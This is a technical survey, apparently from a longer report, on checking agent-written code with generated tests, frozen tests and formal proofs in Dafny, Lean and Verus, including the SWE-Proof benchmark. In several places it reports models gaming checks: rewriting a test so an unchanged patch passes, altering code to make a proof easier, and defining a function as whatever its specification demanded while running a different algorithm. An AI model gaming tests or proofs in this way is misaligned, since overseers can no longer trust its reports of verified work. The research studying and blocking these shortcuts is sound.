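If a patch fails a test and the agent revises it until it passes, the final pass is much weaker evidence that the patch is correct than a pass on the first attempt would be, because the agent was working towards it. The revision may have fixed the fault, or it may have satisfied the test in some narrower way. Wu and colleagues conclude that such a test still belongs in the project's test suite, where it can catch later mistakes, but no longer counts as unseen validation. A test counts as unseen only if the agent sees neither the test nor its result before choosing its final patch.

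Ahmed and colleagues measured this effect on their 449 Verified tasks. They started with one patch and one generated test per task. If the patch failed the test, a language model read the error logs and decided whether to change the patch or the test. It then rewrote its choice, for up to 15 rounds. The system kept a new pair of patch and test if it scored higher on

A test's score is one third of a point if it fails on the old code, plus one third if it passes on the patched code, plus one third multiplied by the share of changed lines that it runs.

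This score does not depend on the issue, so a patch and a test based on the same misreading of the issue can get the maximum score.

The results before and after this refinement were:

| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, before | After | GPT-4o, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches that pass the generated test | 229 | 251 | 176 | 198 |
| Of these, pass the hidden tests | 179 | 187 | 118 | 127 |
| Of these, fail the hidden tests | 50 | 64 | 58 | 71 |
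| Share that fail | 21.8% | 25.5% | 33.0% | 35.9% |

Refinement helped 22 more patches pass the generated test with each model, but most of these were wrong (14 for Claude and 13 for GPT-4o). As a result, more patches pass both sets of tests after refinement, but a larger share of those that pass the generated test are wrong.

The number of patches passing both sets of tests leaves out correct patches that failed the generated test. Claude had 50 of these at the start. One of its eight apparent gains was a patch that was already correct, and refinement broke two other correct patches. The number of tasks with correct patches therefore rose by five, from 229 to 234 of 449, or about one percentage point.

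We can also work out how much less a pass means. A pass multiplies the odds that a patch is correct by

L = (share of correct patches that pass) / (share of wrong patches that pass).

For Claude, L falls from 3.4 before refinement, or (179/229) / (50/220), to 2.7 afterwards, or (187/234) / (64/215). If an agent could make every patch pass, L would be 1, and a pass would not be evidence that the patch is correct.

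Three of Claude's 22 newly passing patches were unchanged and passed because the model had rewritten the test to accept them.

Hiding the test from the model didn't prevent wrong patches from passing. When Claude learned only whether its patch had passed, along with some hints about where the fault was, 13 of 18 newly passing patches were wrong. Without the hints, 8 of 14 were wrong. Ahmed and colleagues also tried revealing the hidden tests, which raised resolved tasks from 229 to 243. Even then, 13 of Claude's patches passed the revealed tests but broke something else. Better tests would have helped, but the model's limited ability to repair the code also held it back.

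InfCode and AdverMCTS both choose their final answers partly with tests from their own loops. Their published gains still count because they were measured on separate hidden tests. But someone using either system on a new problem has no hidden tests, and passing the loop's tests is not an independent check.

### Tests that the repair agent can't change

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o are old models, and newer ones may revise their patches more sensibly. *ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence with a different design. A test agent writes a test from the issue and the faulty code without seeing any patch. The system accepts the test only if the faulty code fails it, then locks it against further changes. A separate repair agent writes a patch and can revise it up to five times using the test's output. The system automatically submits a patch once it passes,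 but the repair agent may submit a failing patch if it thinks the test is wrong.

Django 14765 shows how this can help. The code should raise an error if the `real_apps` argument has the wrong type. The first patch checked the type only if `real_apps` counted as true in Python, so an empty list was never checked. The frozen test used an empty list and failed. The repair agent changed the condition to `if real_apps is not None`, and the patch passed.

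Tao and colleagues used the open model Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B for repairs and compared several sources of tests on SWE-bench Verified:

| Repair agent | Source of the tests | Resolve rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen | No tests | 61.2% |
| Original Qwen | Original Qwen | 57.3% |
| Original Qwen | GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.3% |
| Qwen trained for repair | No tests | 68.3% |
| Qwen trained for repair | Qwen trained for testing | 72.6% |

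Tests from the original Qwen made the results 3.9 points worse. Only 22.2% of its attempts produced a fail-to-pass test, so the repair agent probably broke some good patches to pass bad tests. Tests from GPT-5.6 Sol improved the results by 4.1 points, but a stronger model's test also reflects that model's understanding of the issue, so the gain doesn't come from testing alone.

The trained pair gives a fairer comparison. Tao and colleagues first trained the test agent on examples from a stronger model, then rewarded it for telling correct patches from wrong ones. The reward was zero unless the test failed on the faulty code and passed on the reference fix. For tests that did both, the reward depended on the average of the share of correct patches accepted and the share of wrong patches rejected. It was 0.2 if this average was below 80%, 0.5 if it was higher but not perfect, and 1 if it was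 perfect. Training raised the agent's share of fail-to-pass tests from 22.2% to 62.2%.

The whole system scored 11.4 points higher than the original Qwen without tests. Training the repair agent accounted for 7.1 of those points, and the tests and the revisions they prompted added the other 4.3. Testing and revising also used extra computation, and Tao and colleagues didn't compare this with a repair agent that used the same amount of computation to make more attempts. Freezing the test stops the repair agent from weakening it, but both agents started from the same model and can still misread an issue in the same way.

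## How is agent-written code formally verified, and how often does it succeed?

Formal verification needs a specification and a proof. Most studies of agents supply the specification and measure whether an agent can write the proof, or both the code and the proof.

### The maximum of a list

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. This Dafny method finds the largest number in a list:

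```dafny
method Max(a: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |a| > 0
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < |a| ==> a[k] <= m
  ensures exists k :: 0 <= k < |a| && a[k] == m
{
  m := a[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < |a|
    invariant 1 <= i <= |a|
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] <= m
    invariant exists k :: 0 <= k < i && a[k] == m
  {
    if a[i] > m { m := a[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

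The `requires` line is the precondition, which limits the method to lists with at least one element because an empty list has no maximum. The two `ensures` lines are the postconditions. The first is that the result m is at least as large as every element, and the second is that m is an element of the list. The specification needs both because a method that always returned the first element would meet the second postcondition, and a method that returned the sum of the elements' absolute values would meet the first.

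The verifier can't run the loop on every possible list, so it relies on a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the first pass and after every pass. Here the invariant is that m is the largest of the first i elements. The verifier uses no other information about m and i inside the loop or after it.

From the code and these annotations, Dafny derives a set of proof obligations, which are logical statements that must all be true. Write n for the length of the list. The obligations are:

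1. Every index is in range. The precondition gives n ≥ 1, so a[0] exists. Inside the loop, 1 ≤ i < n, so a[i] exists.
2. The invariant is true before the first pass. At that point i = 1 and m = a[0], and a[0] is the largest of the first one elements.
3. Each pass preserves the invariant. If a[i] > m, the new m is a[i], which is larger than all the earlier elements because none of them exceeded the old m. If a[i] ≤ m, then m doesn't change and is still the largest. The counter goes up to i + 1, which is at most n because i < n.
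4. The invariant implies the postconditions when the loop ends. The loop stops when i < n is false. Since i ≤ n, this means that i = n, so "the first i elements" are the whole list.
5. The loop does end. The number n − i falls by one on each pass and can't go below zero.

If the programmer had typed `a[i] < m`, the third obligation would be false and Dafny would report that the loop may not maintain its invariant. Dafny also reports an error if someone deletes the second invariant from the correct program, because it can no longer prove the first postcondition. A failed verification can therefore mean that the code is wrong or only that the proof is incomplete.

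### Automatic solvers and proof assistants

Dafny passes its obligations to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of logical formulas. The solver proves an obligation by showing that no values would make it false. Verus works similarly for Rust, and SPARK for a subset of Ada. The agent writes the code and annotations such as invariants, and the solver finds the steps of the proof.

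Solvers sometimes run out of time or give up on a true statement. Dafny then reports which obligation failed and where, and it can sometimes provide a counterexample. Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche (2026), in *DafnyPro*, give an example in which the missing step looks trivial. A method decides whether a value occurs exactly once in an array. Its invariants correctly count the value in the first i elements, but Dafny couldn't prove the postcondition, which concerns the whole array, until the code included this line:

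```dafny
assert a[..] == a[..a.Length];
```

The assertion states that an array equals the slice containing all its elements. Dafny can prove this easily once someone writes it down.

In a proof assistant such as Lean, the agent has to write the proof itself. Lean programs often use recursion instead of loops, so the maximum might look like this:

```lean
def maxFrom (m : Int) : List Int → Int
  | [] => m
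  | x :: xs => maxFrom (max m x) xs
```

The function starts with a number m and replaces it with each larger element it meets. The proof of the first postcondition needs the fact that the result is never below the starting number:

```lean
theorem le_maxFrom (m : Int) (xs : List Int) :
    m ≤ maxFrom m xs := by
  induction xs generalizing m with
  | nil => exact Int.le_refl m
  | cons x xs ih =>
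    exact Int.le_trans (Int.le_max_left m x) (ih (max m x))
```

This is a proof by induction. For an empty list, the result is m itself. For a longer list, m is at most max(m, x), and by the induction hypothesis `ih`, max(m, x) is at most the result for the rest of the list. Lean checks these steps with a small program called the kernel, while a Dafny result depends on much more software, including the solver and the code that translates programs into formulas.

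When a Lean proof gets stuck, Lean displays the available facts and the statement still to prove. Suppose the agent leaves `generalizing m` out of an induction. The induction hypothesis then covers only a search that starts from m, but the goal is about one that starts from max(m, x). Lean displays both statements, and the agent has to work out that it needs a more general hypothesis. Lean has automatic tactics for routine steps, but they often fail at a step like this.

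### Repairing a proof from the verifier's errors

Agents usually write a first attempt, run the verifier and use its error messages to try again. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, used a simple version of this loop:

1. A language model receives a file containing the specification, with gaps for the code and the proof.
2. The model fills the gaps, and a script inserts its answers into the original file, so the model can't change the specification.
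3. The script rejects known ways around the verifier, such as Lean's `sorry`, which stands for a missing proof, or Dafny's `assume`, which accepts a statement without proof.
4. The verifier checks the file. If it finds errors, the model receives them and tries again, usually up to five attempts in total.

The third step is necessary because models sometimes take shortcuts. Banerjee and colleagues describe a model that only had to add invariants to a program but also changed `b := a+1` to `b := a`, which made the proof easier. Their tool strips the annotations from each answer and rejects the answer unless the remaining code matches the original. It also deletes invariants that Dafny can't prove and checks whether the rest are enough for the proof, so the model doesn't waste attempts on an invariant it doesn't need.

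In *AxDafny*, Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026) present a system of the same name for Dafny. It allows 20 attempts and adds a memory, so each new attempt starts with the previous answer, the errors it produced and a running summary of lessons from earlier attempts. A second language model looks for shortcuts that the fixed rules miss.

### Success rates on small programs

Bursuc and colleagues collected 12,504 specifications and tested nine models on those that passed their quality checks. Their headline results from September 2025 were about 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. These figures count a task as solved if any of the nine models solved it, so the best single models did considerably worse:

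| Language | Any of nine models | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Verus | 44% | 30.9% (GPT-5) |
| Lean | 27% | 17.9% (GPT-5) |

The three languages had different mixes of tasks, but they ranked in the same order by success rate on tasks from one collection, Verina (87%, 47% and 25%). In Verus, code must also avoid overflow, which happens when a number becomes too large for its fixed space in memory. In Lean, the models saw the state of their proof only five times, whereas a person writing Lean sees it continuously.

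A longer loop largely removed the difficulty in Lean. Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, a master's thesis at MIT, first ran GPT-5.4 on 423 of the Lean tasks with five attempts and no reasoning before each answer. Yao then allowed reasoning, kept all attempts in one conversation and let the model search Lean's mathematical library. Each search or submission used up part of a fixed budget of model calls:

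| Tasks | Five attempts, no reasoning | 10 calls with reasoning and search | 50 calls with reasoning and search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic on big numbers (62) | 9.7% | 19.4% | 87.1% |
| VerifiedCogen (172) | 33.1% | 75.0% | 96.5% |
| Verina (189) | 21.7% | 60.3% | 96.3% |
| All (423) | 24.6% | 60.3% | 95.0% |

The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much each one helped. But the low Lean scores of 2025 clearly reflected the short loop as well as the difficulty of the proofs. GPT-5.4 solved 20 of the big-number tasks in its first 20 calls and another 22 in the next ten. Yao also tried dividing the 50 calls among subagents that explored different proofs, but the first version solved only 67.8% of the tasks. A later version used fewer tokens on tasks of medium difficulty, but the single long conversation still did best on the hardest ones.

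The usual test for Dafny is DafnyBench, a collection of 782 programs from which researchers removed the invariants and assertions. The model has to restore enough annotations for Dafny to finish the proof, and it may not change the code or specification. AxDafny with Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 725 programs (92.7%), compared with 68.5% for the same model with a single attempt. Most of the gain came in the first five attempts. Breen and colleagues give the previous record as DafnyPro's 86.2%, but Bursuc and colleagues had already reported 89.2% for Claude Opus 4.1 alone. AxDafny's improvement over earlier work may therefore be closer to 3.5 percentage points than 6.5, unless the earlier run checked less strictly for altered code.

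*Verina* (2025) contains 189 Lean tasks, each with a description, reference code, a specification and tests. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, by Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026), reports that the best model in the original study proved 4.9% of the theorems. Their system, EasyProver, runs many copies of Anthropic's Fable 5 model in parallel and had resolved all 189 tasks by October 2026.

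"Resolved" means that EasyProver proved either the theorem or its opposite. A proof of the opposite shows that the reference code does not meet its specification. Ganguly and colleagues don't say how many of the 189 results were proofs of the opposite, but an earlier system from the company Harmonic proved 160 theorems and refuted 23. The 189 results are very strong evidence that agents can settle small Lean theorems, but they don't mean that agents verified 189 correct programs. GPT-5.4 reached 96.3% in Yao's experiment, probably because it wrote its own code and so was not affected by errors in the reference code.

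CLEVER, another Lean benchmark, shows the same rapid progress. In the original study, models wrote code and proved it correct for at most 14 of 161 tasks. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) reports that three newer agents succeeded on 67.9% to 92.3% of the tasks with sound specifications, which made up only about half of the benchmark.

### Verified programs that fail their tests

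Breen and colleagues also translated 250 programming contest problems into Dafny specifications. The agent had to write both the code and the annotations. AxDafny produced verified programs for 75 of 100 easy problems, 52 of 100 medium ones and 14 of 50 hard ones, or 56.4% overall. GPT-5.5 reached 11.6% with a single attempt, so some of the difference comes from AxDafny having more tries.

The researchers then compiled the verified programs for the easy and medium problems into Python and ran the original contest tests:

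| Problems | Verified | Passed the tests | Too slow | Too much memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75 | 32 | 39 | 4 |
| Medium | 52 | 6 | 44 | 2 |

Only 38 of the 127 verified programs (30%) passed. None of the failures was a wrong answer, but this is only weak evidence that the specifications were right, because a program that times out produces no output for the test to check.

The specifications describe the correct answer but set no limit on time or memory, so an agent can choose a slow method that is easy to prove correct. Dafny's translation into Python also slows programs down, particularly those that use sets and maps. The results don't show how much each cause contributed. Breen and colleagues conclude that verification success and test performance measure different things, and a team that needs fast code has to check its speed separately.

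### When the agent also writes the theorems

Miranda, Daruru and colleagues (2026), in *VeriBench*, give an agent a Python file and no specification. The agent has to rewrite the program in Lean, decide which theorems describe its intended behaviour, and prove them. The main score for a set of files is

(t · p · e)^(1/3),

where t measures whether the files compile, p whether the agent proved its theorems without `sorry`, and e how closely those theorems match the ones that people wrote for the same programs. Because the score multiplies the three parts, a low value for any of them pulls the result down.

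On VeriBench, Codex with GPT-5.4 scored 0.29, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.22, and Leanstral v2, a model made for Lean, scored 0.10. Every file from Codex and Claude Code compiled, but e was at most 0.105 for both. Neither could have scored more than 0.47 even if it had proved every theorem it wrote, so low scores on VeriBench don't mean that agents rarely find proofs.

A language model judges how well the theorems match, and the researchers haven't calibrated it directly against human judgments. Miranda and colleagues report higher scores for the same agents (0.42, 0.36 and 0.23) in a conference abstract, but those include two extra factors for the quality of the reference files, so they don't measure the agents alone. The benchmark has 884 tasks, but these scores come from 176 Lean files that cover only part of it.

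### Vero: whole repositories

Real programs have many functions that depend on each other. *VeriSoftBench* (2026) first brought this problem to Lean with 500 proof obligations from existing projects, but it keeps the code fixed. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) also let agents write the code.

Vero contains 43 Lean repositories with 743 functions to implement and 2,705 specifications to prove. The researchers translated 13 of them from projects in Dafny, Verus and Coq, another proof assistant, and 30 from Python libraries. In one mode, the agent receives working reference code and only has to prove the specifications. In the other, it receives the functions' names and types and writes both the code and the proofs. A repository counts as complete only if the agent proves every specification within 90 minutes:

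| Agent | Complete, code and proof | Complete, proof only | Specifications proved, code and proof | Specifications proved, proof only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 27 | 25 | 87.3% | 85.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 10 | 59.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5, medium effort | 2 | 6 | 65.0% | 60.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 | 2 | 47.0% | 45.7% |

The average repository has 63 specifications. If an agent had an independent 87.3% chance of proving each one, it would complete a repository of that size about once in 5,000 tries. GPT-5.5 completed 27 of 43 repositories, so its failures must be concentrated in a few of them. Ten of the 43 were not completed by any agent in either mode.

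One of those ten is piggybank, a smart contract (a program that runs on a blockchain). In both modes, every agent proved the same 17 specifications and failed to prove the same six. The 17 describe a single call to the contract. One of them, for example, says that nobody can deposit a negative amount. The other six cover every state the blockchain can reach, including the rule that the contract's recorded balance always matches its real one. Proving this rule requires an invariant that every possible transaction preserves, much as the maximum program needed one that held on every pass through its loop.

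Agents that completed a repository usually proved a library of helper theorems first, which made up more than 70% of the lines in a typical complete proof. GPT-5.5 wrote 99 helper theorems for a contract that records deposits, alongside proofs of the contract's 79 specifications. One specification requires a batch of deposits to have the same effect as making them one at a time. Induction fails on that statement alone, so the agent proved a stronger one that also includes the conditions that the intermediate states are valid and certain settings don't change.

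Proofs can be much easier when agents also write the code. The munkres library assigns workers to jobs at the lowest total cost. Its reference code uses the Hungarian algorithm, which is fast but needs a complicated invariant to verify, and no agent proved more than 12 of its 19 specifications. When the agents could write their own code, three of the four replaced the algorithm with one that tries every possible assignment, and proved all 19. Twenty workers and twenty jobs have about 2.4 × 10^18 possible assignments, so the verified program would be too slow for all but very small problems.

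Some simplifications avoid this drawback. In one repository, Claude Sonnet 5 replaced hand-written list-merging code with a sorting function from Lean's standard library, which already had the theorems it needed. It proved all 109 specifications, compared with 81 for the reference code.

A team can also start with a slow verified program and make it faster. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026), agents searched for a faster version of an existing program and proved the two equivalent. They found faster, verified versions of single Lean functions and larger applications.

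Writing the code also gives an agent more ways to fail. Claude Opus 4.8 proved 116 of 127 specifications for a compression library when it was given the reference code. When it had to write the code itself, it left three functions empty in one file, so the repository no longer compiled and the agent scored zero. Seven of the 344 runs in the study ended with broken code like this. Seventeen combinations of agent and repository were complete only with the reference code, while 13 were complete only when the agent wrote its own.

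Agents rarely went back to change their code once they had started the proofs. In an algebra library, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote its own version of a small helper function and then had to prove that it matched the reference version. Attempts at this theorem appear in 16 of its scratch files. The agent could have avoided the problem by copying the reference definition.

The 90-minute limit also affects the comparison, because Claude Opus 4.8 typically wrote most of its proof text in the last half hour and might have completed more repositories with more time.

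Some failures come from Vero's strict rules about what counts as a proof. In base58, a library for encoding data as text, GPT-5.5 ran compiled code on each of the 58 characters to show that encoding and decoding preserve it. The claim is true, but the grader rejected the proof because Lean's kernel had not checked the calculation. The grader rejected proofs for 28 of the 53 specifications in that run for this kind of reason.

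Other rules block real cheating. During the benchmark's development, one agent defined a function for finding the lowest-weight path as whatever value the specification required, which made the proofs trivial. It then attached a separate, ordinary algorithm for the computer to run. The program's answers matched the reference code's on 20,440 generated graphs, so it would also have passed a differential test, but the proofs did not apply to the algorithm that ran. The grader now rejects this construction.

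Vero's Python-based tasks are new Lean versions of the libraries, so a successful proof doesn't cover the original Python code.

### Proofs about Rust programs

In October 2026, Ganguly and colleagues worked with code closer to ordinary software. They had an agent write Rust solutions to problems from the programming site LeetCode, then used a tool called Aeneas to translate the programs into Lean. They kept a program only if the Rust version passed its tests and both versions gave the same outputs. Of 2,356 problems, 2,045 produced a Rust and Lean pair that met both conditions.

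The translated programs are harder to verify because they include the limits of computer arithmetic. Integers in the maximum program can be any size, so `i + 1` always works, but in the Rust version `i` has a fixed size and the addition could overflow. The proof has to show that this never happens, for example because `i` is smaller than the length of the list and the length fits within that fixed size. It also has to rule out failures such as division by zero.

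A second agent wrote theorems about the programs, and EasyProver tried to prove or refute the theorems without changing them. It attempted 1,997 of the 2,000 sampled theorems, with 30 minutes for each. It proved 1,054 (52.7% of the sample) and left 943 unresolved. The success rate was 66.7% for theorems about easy LeetCode problems and 37.6% for hard ones. It also ranged from 84.1% for theorems about edge cases to 31.0% for explicit contracts.

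This 52.7% is much lower than EasyProver's 100% on Verina, but some of the unresolved theorems may be false. A quick search for counterexamples had removed the most obviously false theorems before the sample was drawn, and EasyProver refuted none of those that remained. The 52.7% is also a share of theorems, not programs. One program could have several theorems in the sample, and proving that it never crashes, for instance, doesn't show that it returns the right answer.

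The programs are also simpler than the study's title suggests. Each is a single function that takes ordinary data and returns a result, without hash tables or stored state. The study is good evidence that machine arithmetic and translated loops are still difficult for a very strong prover, but it doesn't measure how often agents could verify a large Rust application.

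## Can a patch to a real repository be checked by proof?

The agents in the Vero study verified whole repositories, but only new versions written in Lean, so the proofs did not cover the original Python. An agent that fixes a GitHub issue must change the real code, which usually has no specification and calls many functions that nobody has verified.

The paper on *PatchPilot* (2025), an early repair agent, mentions "Early Attempts on Formal Verification" in its subtitle. The agent resolved 268 tasks on SWE-bench Verified, but a task counts as resolved when the patch passes hidden tests, so the score isn't evidence about proofs. The position paper *AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* (2026) includes handwritten formal versions of selected SWE-bench bugs. In *SWE-PROOF* (2026), Ma, Mikek and colleagues produced specifications and proofs for all 500 Verified tasks, using language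 models for most of the work.

### Proving only the code that changed

Ma and colleagues built SWE-Proof with a pipeline named BenchProofer, which starts from an issue and its reference fix. A language model reads both, along with the old code and the hidden tests, and writes five things:

1. A specification of the functions that the fix changes.
2. A formal version of the fixed code, in the verifier's own language.
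3. A formal version of the old, faulty code.
4. Axioms, which are assumptions about the unchanged functions that the new code calls.
5. A Python patch that makes the same change as the formal version.

The verifier must accept the fixed version and reject the old one under the same specification. Ma and colleagues ran this check separately with three verifiers. Nagini checks Python code with added preconditions and postconditions, and Velvet checks programs in a small language inside Lean. Both rely on automatic solvers. The third is plain Lean, in which an agent writes the proof.

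In the task matplotlib-24177, for example, Matplotlib cut off part of some histograms because it set the range of the axes from a simplified outline. The simplification dropped some points, which could then lie outside the visible area.

Let V be the list of points on the full outline. The fixed function should return the four sides of a box, x_min, x_max, y_min and y_max. If V is empty, it returns no box. Otherwise the specification has two conditions:

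- For every point (x, y) in V, x_min ≤ x ≤ x_max and y_min ≤ y ≤ y_max.
- Some point in V has x = x_min, and likewise some point lies on each of the other three sides.

The first condition keeps the whole outline in view. The second makes the box as small as possible, because an enormous box would always satisfy the first.

The code gets its points from an existing function, `sampledVertices` in the Lean version, which can either simplify the outline or keep every point. Ma and colleagues don't verify this function. They assume one fact about it, that it returns exactly V when simplification is off:

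sampledVertices(V, false) = V.

The Lean program starts with a box whose four sides are all set by the first point, then goes through the other points and expands the box where necessary. The proof resembles the one for the maximum of a list. After each step, the box fits the points processed so far, and by the axiom, the program has processed all of V when it finishes.

The old code fails because it uses the simplified outline. Suppose V contains (0, 0), (1, 5) and (2, 0), and the simplification drops the middle point. The old code then returns y_max = 0, but the first condition requires 5 ≤ y_max.

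This approach suits Verified because its fixes are small. The median reference fix adds four lines to one file, and the specifications for Nagini describe an average of 1.41 functions per task.

### Axioms for the rest of the repository

For each unchanged function that needs an axiom, an agent builds a fuzzer, a program that calls the function with random inputs and some that the agent chose. Another agent drafts the axiom and revises it if an input contradicts it or if it is too weak to complete the proof. An axiom can state less than the function guarantees, as long as the proof can still be completed. An axiom can't describe a function that the fix changes, because the proof could then assume that the fix works.

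Django 11179 needs a more careful axiom than matplotlib's. When a program deletes a database record, Django should clear the identifier on the in-memory copy, but a shortcut for simple deletions skipped this step. The fix is one line. The Nagini proof assumes that Django's existing deletion function tries to remove the given record and either returns a non-negative count or refuses the deletion. The axiom doesn't state when the database refuses, because otherwise an agent could write code that relied on predicting a refusal, which real code can't do.

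Across the 500 tasks, the Nagini proofs use 264 axioms, the Velvet proofs 80 and the Lean proofs only 3. A Lean proof can often define a function that the patch leaves unchanged in full, or prove a theorem that holds whatever that function does. In Django 11179, for example, an unchanged function decides whether a record qualifies for the shortcut, and the Lean theorem holds for every possible rule the function could use.

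A proof with fewer axioms can establish less. The Velvet version of Django 11179 has no axioms because it takes the number of deleted rows as an input. It therefore proves nothing about whether the code sent the database a delete request for the right record.

Separate auditing agents later tested the axioms against the real functions. Including the later extension to SWE-bench Pro, these tests recorded 25.7 million observations, none of which contradicted an axiom in the final release. This is strong evidence against obvious errors, but the observations are samples. A proof that depends on an axiom covers every input only if the axiom also holds for the untested inputs.

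### Attacking the specification

A proof is useless if the specification is too weak, and correct code can't pass if it is too strong. BenchProofer therefore puts each task through a series of checks, which Ma and colleagues call gates. These are the main ones:

| Gate | What happens | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | The verifier checks the fixed version | The formal code or proof is wrong |
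| Discrimination | The verifier checks the old version | The specification allows the original bug |
| Mutation | The verifier checks copies of the fixed version with one small change each | The specification misses small errors |
| Completeness | Language models write wrong code that might satisfy the specification | The specification is too weak |
| Soundness | Language models look for inputs on which the specification contradicts the fixed repository | The specification is too strong |
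| Conformance | A program runs the formal version and the fixed Python function on the same inputs | The formal version describes different code |
| Equivalence | A language model compares the formal version with the reference fix step by step | The two make different changes |
| Leakage | A language model tries to work out the fix from the specification | The specification gives away the answer |

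A failed verification doesn't always mean that the code is wrong. BenchProofer therefore keeps a wrong program as a permanent test for Velvet and Lean only if it comes with an input on which the program breaks the specification.

The completeness gate exposed a weakness in an early Nagini specification for Django 11179. The verifier accepted a program that discarded the count returned by the deletion function and read the number of deleted rows from the database. Real code would need a second query to do this, but one of Django's tests requires exactly one. Ma and colleagues rewrote the specification so that programs couldn't read the database's counters, then collected 20 attacks on the new version. The verifier rejected 18, and one used a construction that the tool couldn't translate. The remaining attack passed verification, but when they turned it into a Python patch, it also passed the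 hidden tests, so it was a correct alternative.

The specifications for the three verifiers on this task all passed the gates, but each is different. The Nagini specification requires the identifier to stay unchanged if the deletion fails. The Velvet and Lean specifications don't cover failed deletions, so code that cleared the identifier too early could still satisfy them.

Across both benchmarks, the verifiers rejected 99.17% of 25,457 mutants, and the conformance tests found no disagreement on more than 187 million inputs. These figures are for the final versions, after BenchProofer had sent failures back for revision. Language models wrote the specifications and most of the attacks, so the same misunderstandings may appear in both. Ma and colleagues inspected some tasks by hand, but not all 500.

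### Three gaps that no proof crosses

Ma and colleagues' central claim is that a patch will pass the hidden tests if the verifier has accepted an equivalent formal version. For this to be true, four conditions must hold:

1. The specification includes everything that the issue and the hidden tests require.
2. The axioms are true of the real functions.
3. The formal version satisfies the specification, given the axioms.
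4. The Python patch behaves like the formal version.

Only condition 3 has a machine-checked proof. The other conditions concern whether the specification matches the issue, whether each axiom matches the real function, and whether the formal version matches the Python patch. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they support these conditions with tests and audits rather than proofs.

The formal version can differ from the Python patch in ways that are easy to overlook. The matplotlib proof uses exact fractions for coordinates, but Python normally uses floating-point numbers, so the theorem doesn't cover rounding or the special value for "not a number". Other proofs treat text as a list of numbers, or ignore its content where the authors judged that it didn't matter. The conformance tests can expose a bad choice, but with Velvet and Lean they run an agent-written Python translation of the formal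 version. Ma and colleagues call this translation the weakest link in the guarantee.

The link between the verified code and the Python patch is weaker still for patches that agents write during the evaluation. Three language models read both and vote on whether they behave the same. They rejected only 24 of 4,987 submissions (0.5%). All 4,987 had already passed the hidden tests, so obvious mismatches should be rare, but the models may also have missed subtle ones.

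Django 16667, the date field that crashed on enormous numbers, shows that a valid proof can leave out behaviour that the tests check. Claude Opus 4.8 made the existing error handler catch this error too, so the field returned the submitted values as text. It then wrote a specification with only two outcomes, a valid date or a fallback. Nagini accepted the proof at the first attempt, but the patch failed the hidden tests, which require the exact text "0-0-0".

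The specification couldn't distinguish the two kinds of text because it didn't include the text. Ma and colleagues count the patch as wrong, but the agent's solution is essentially the alternative that Aggarwal and Hu had defended. The example shows that a proof doesn't guarantee success on the hidden tests. It is weaker evidence that the agent misunderstood the issue.

### Does a specification help an agent?

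Ma and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.8 on all 500 tasks with different kinds of help. The agent could run the repository's existing tests. In the settings that require a proof, a patch counts as successful only if it passes the hidden tests, the verifier accepts the formal code and the judges agree that the two match. These are the main results, in percent:

| Help for the agent | Required for success | Nagini | Velvet | Lean |
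|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Hidden tests | 85.0 | 85.0 | 85.0 |
| Verifier; agent writes its own specification | Hidden tests | 85.6 | 85.0 | 83.8 |
| Verifier; agent writes its own specification | Hidden tests and proof | 84.0 | 85.4 | 84.6 |
| Location of the fix | Hidden tests | 88.2 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| Correct specification, location and verifier | Hidden tests | 96.2 | 94.0 | 95.2 |
| Correct specification, location and verifier | Hidden tests and proof | 95.0 | 94.0 | 93.6 |

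(The settings without a verifier have a single result, which the table repeats in each column.)

Writing its own specification didn't help the agent. In four repeated runs with Nagini, its average resolve rate was 0.25 points lower than with no help, a difference well within chance. Giving agents a correct specification raised the average resolve rate across the three verifiers to 95.1%. The agents kept almost every clause, so they didn't reach this score by weakening the requirements.

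A correct specification also reveals which functions need to change, so the fair comparison is with an agent given only the location. Such an agent scored 88.2% in Ma and colleagues' main results, and they conclude from this that the specification adds 6.9 points and that most of the improvement doesn't come from the location. Their repeated runs suggest otherwise. Agents given only the location scored 91.4%, 93.0%, 91.8% and 93.0%, an average of 92.3%, and every run was above the published 88.2%.

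Over the same four runs, agents with a correct Nagini specification averaged 96.45%. That is 11.4 points higher than with no help, with 7.25 points due to the location and 4.15 to the specification. These averages are better evidence than a single run, and they reverse the conclusion about which kind of help matters more. On fixes that involve several files, the specification and location together added 19.8 points, but the specification added nothing beyond the location. It added 10.7 points on tasks where the fix had to make three to five tests pass, and 8.8 on matplotlib tasks.

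Agents that knew the location and wrote their own specifications produced patches that passed the hidden tests on 89.8% to 92.4% of tasks. That looks like an improvement over 88.2%, but not over 92.3%, the higher average for location alone.

Later models reach similar scores without a specification. On 42 tasks that would take developers one to four hours, Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 61.3% without help and 82.7% with a correct Nagini specification. Vals AI reports 90% for Claude Opus 5 on the same tasks, using a different setup and no specification. The newer model may have reproduced some fixes from its training data, but its higher score still leaves less room for a specification to improve results on these tests.

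### What a correct specification gives away

An agent working on a new issue would not normally have a specification like this. BenchProofer wrote each one with access to the reference fix and the hidden tests, then checked it until it described the behaviour they require. Each specification therefore contained answers to most of the questions that the issue left open.

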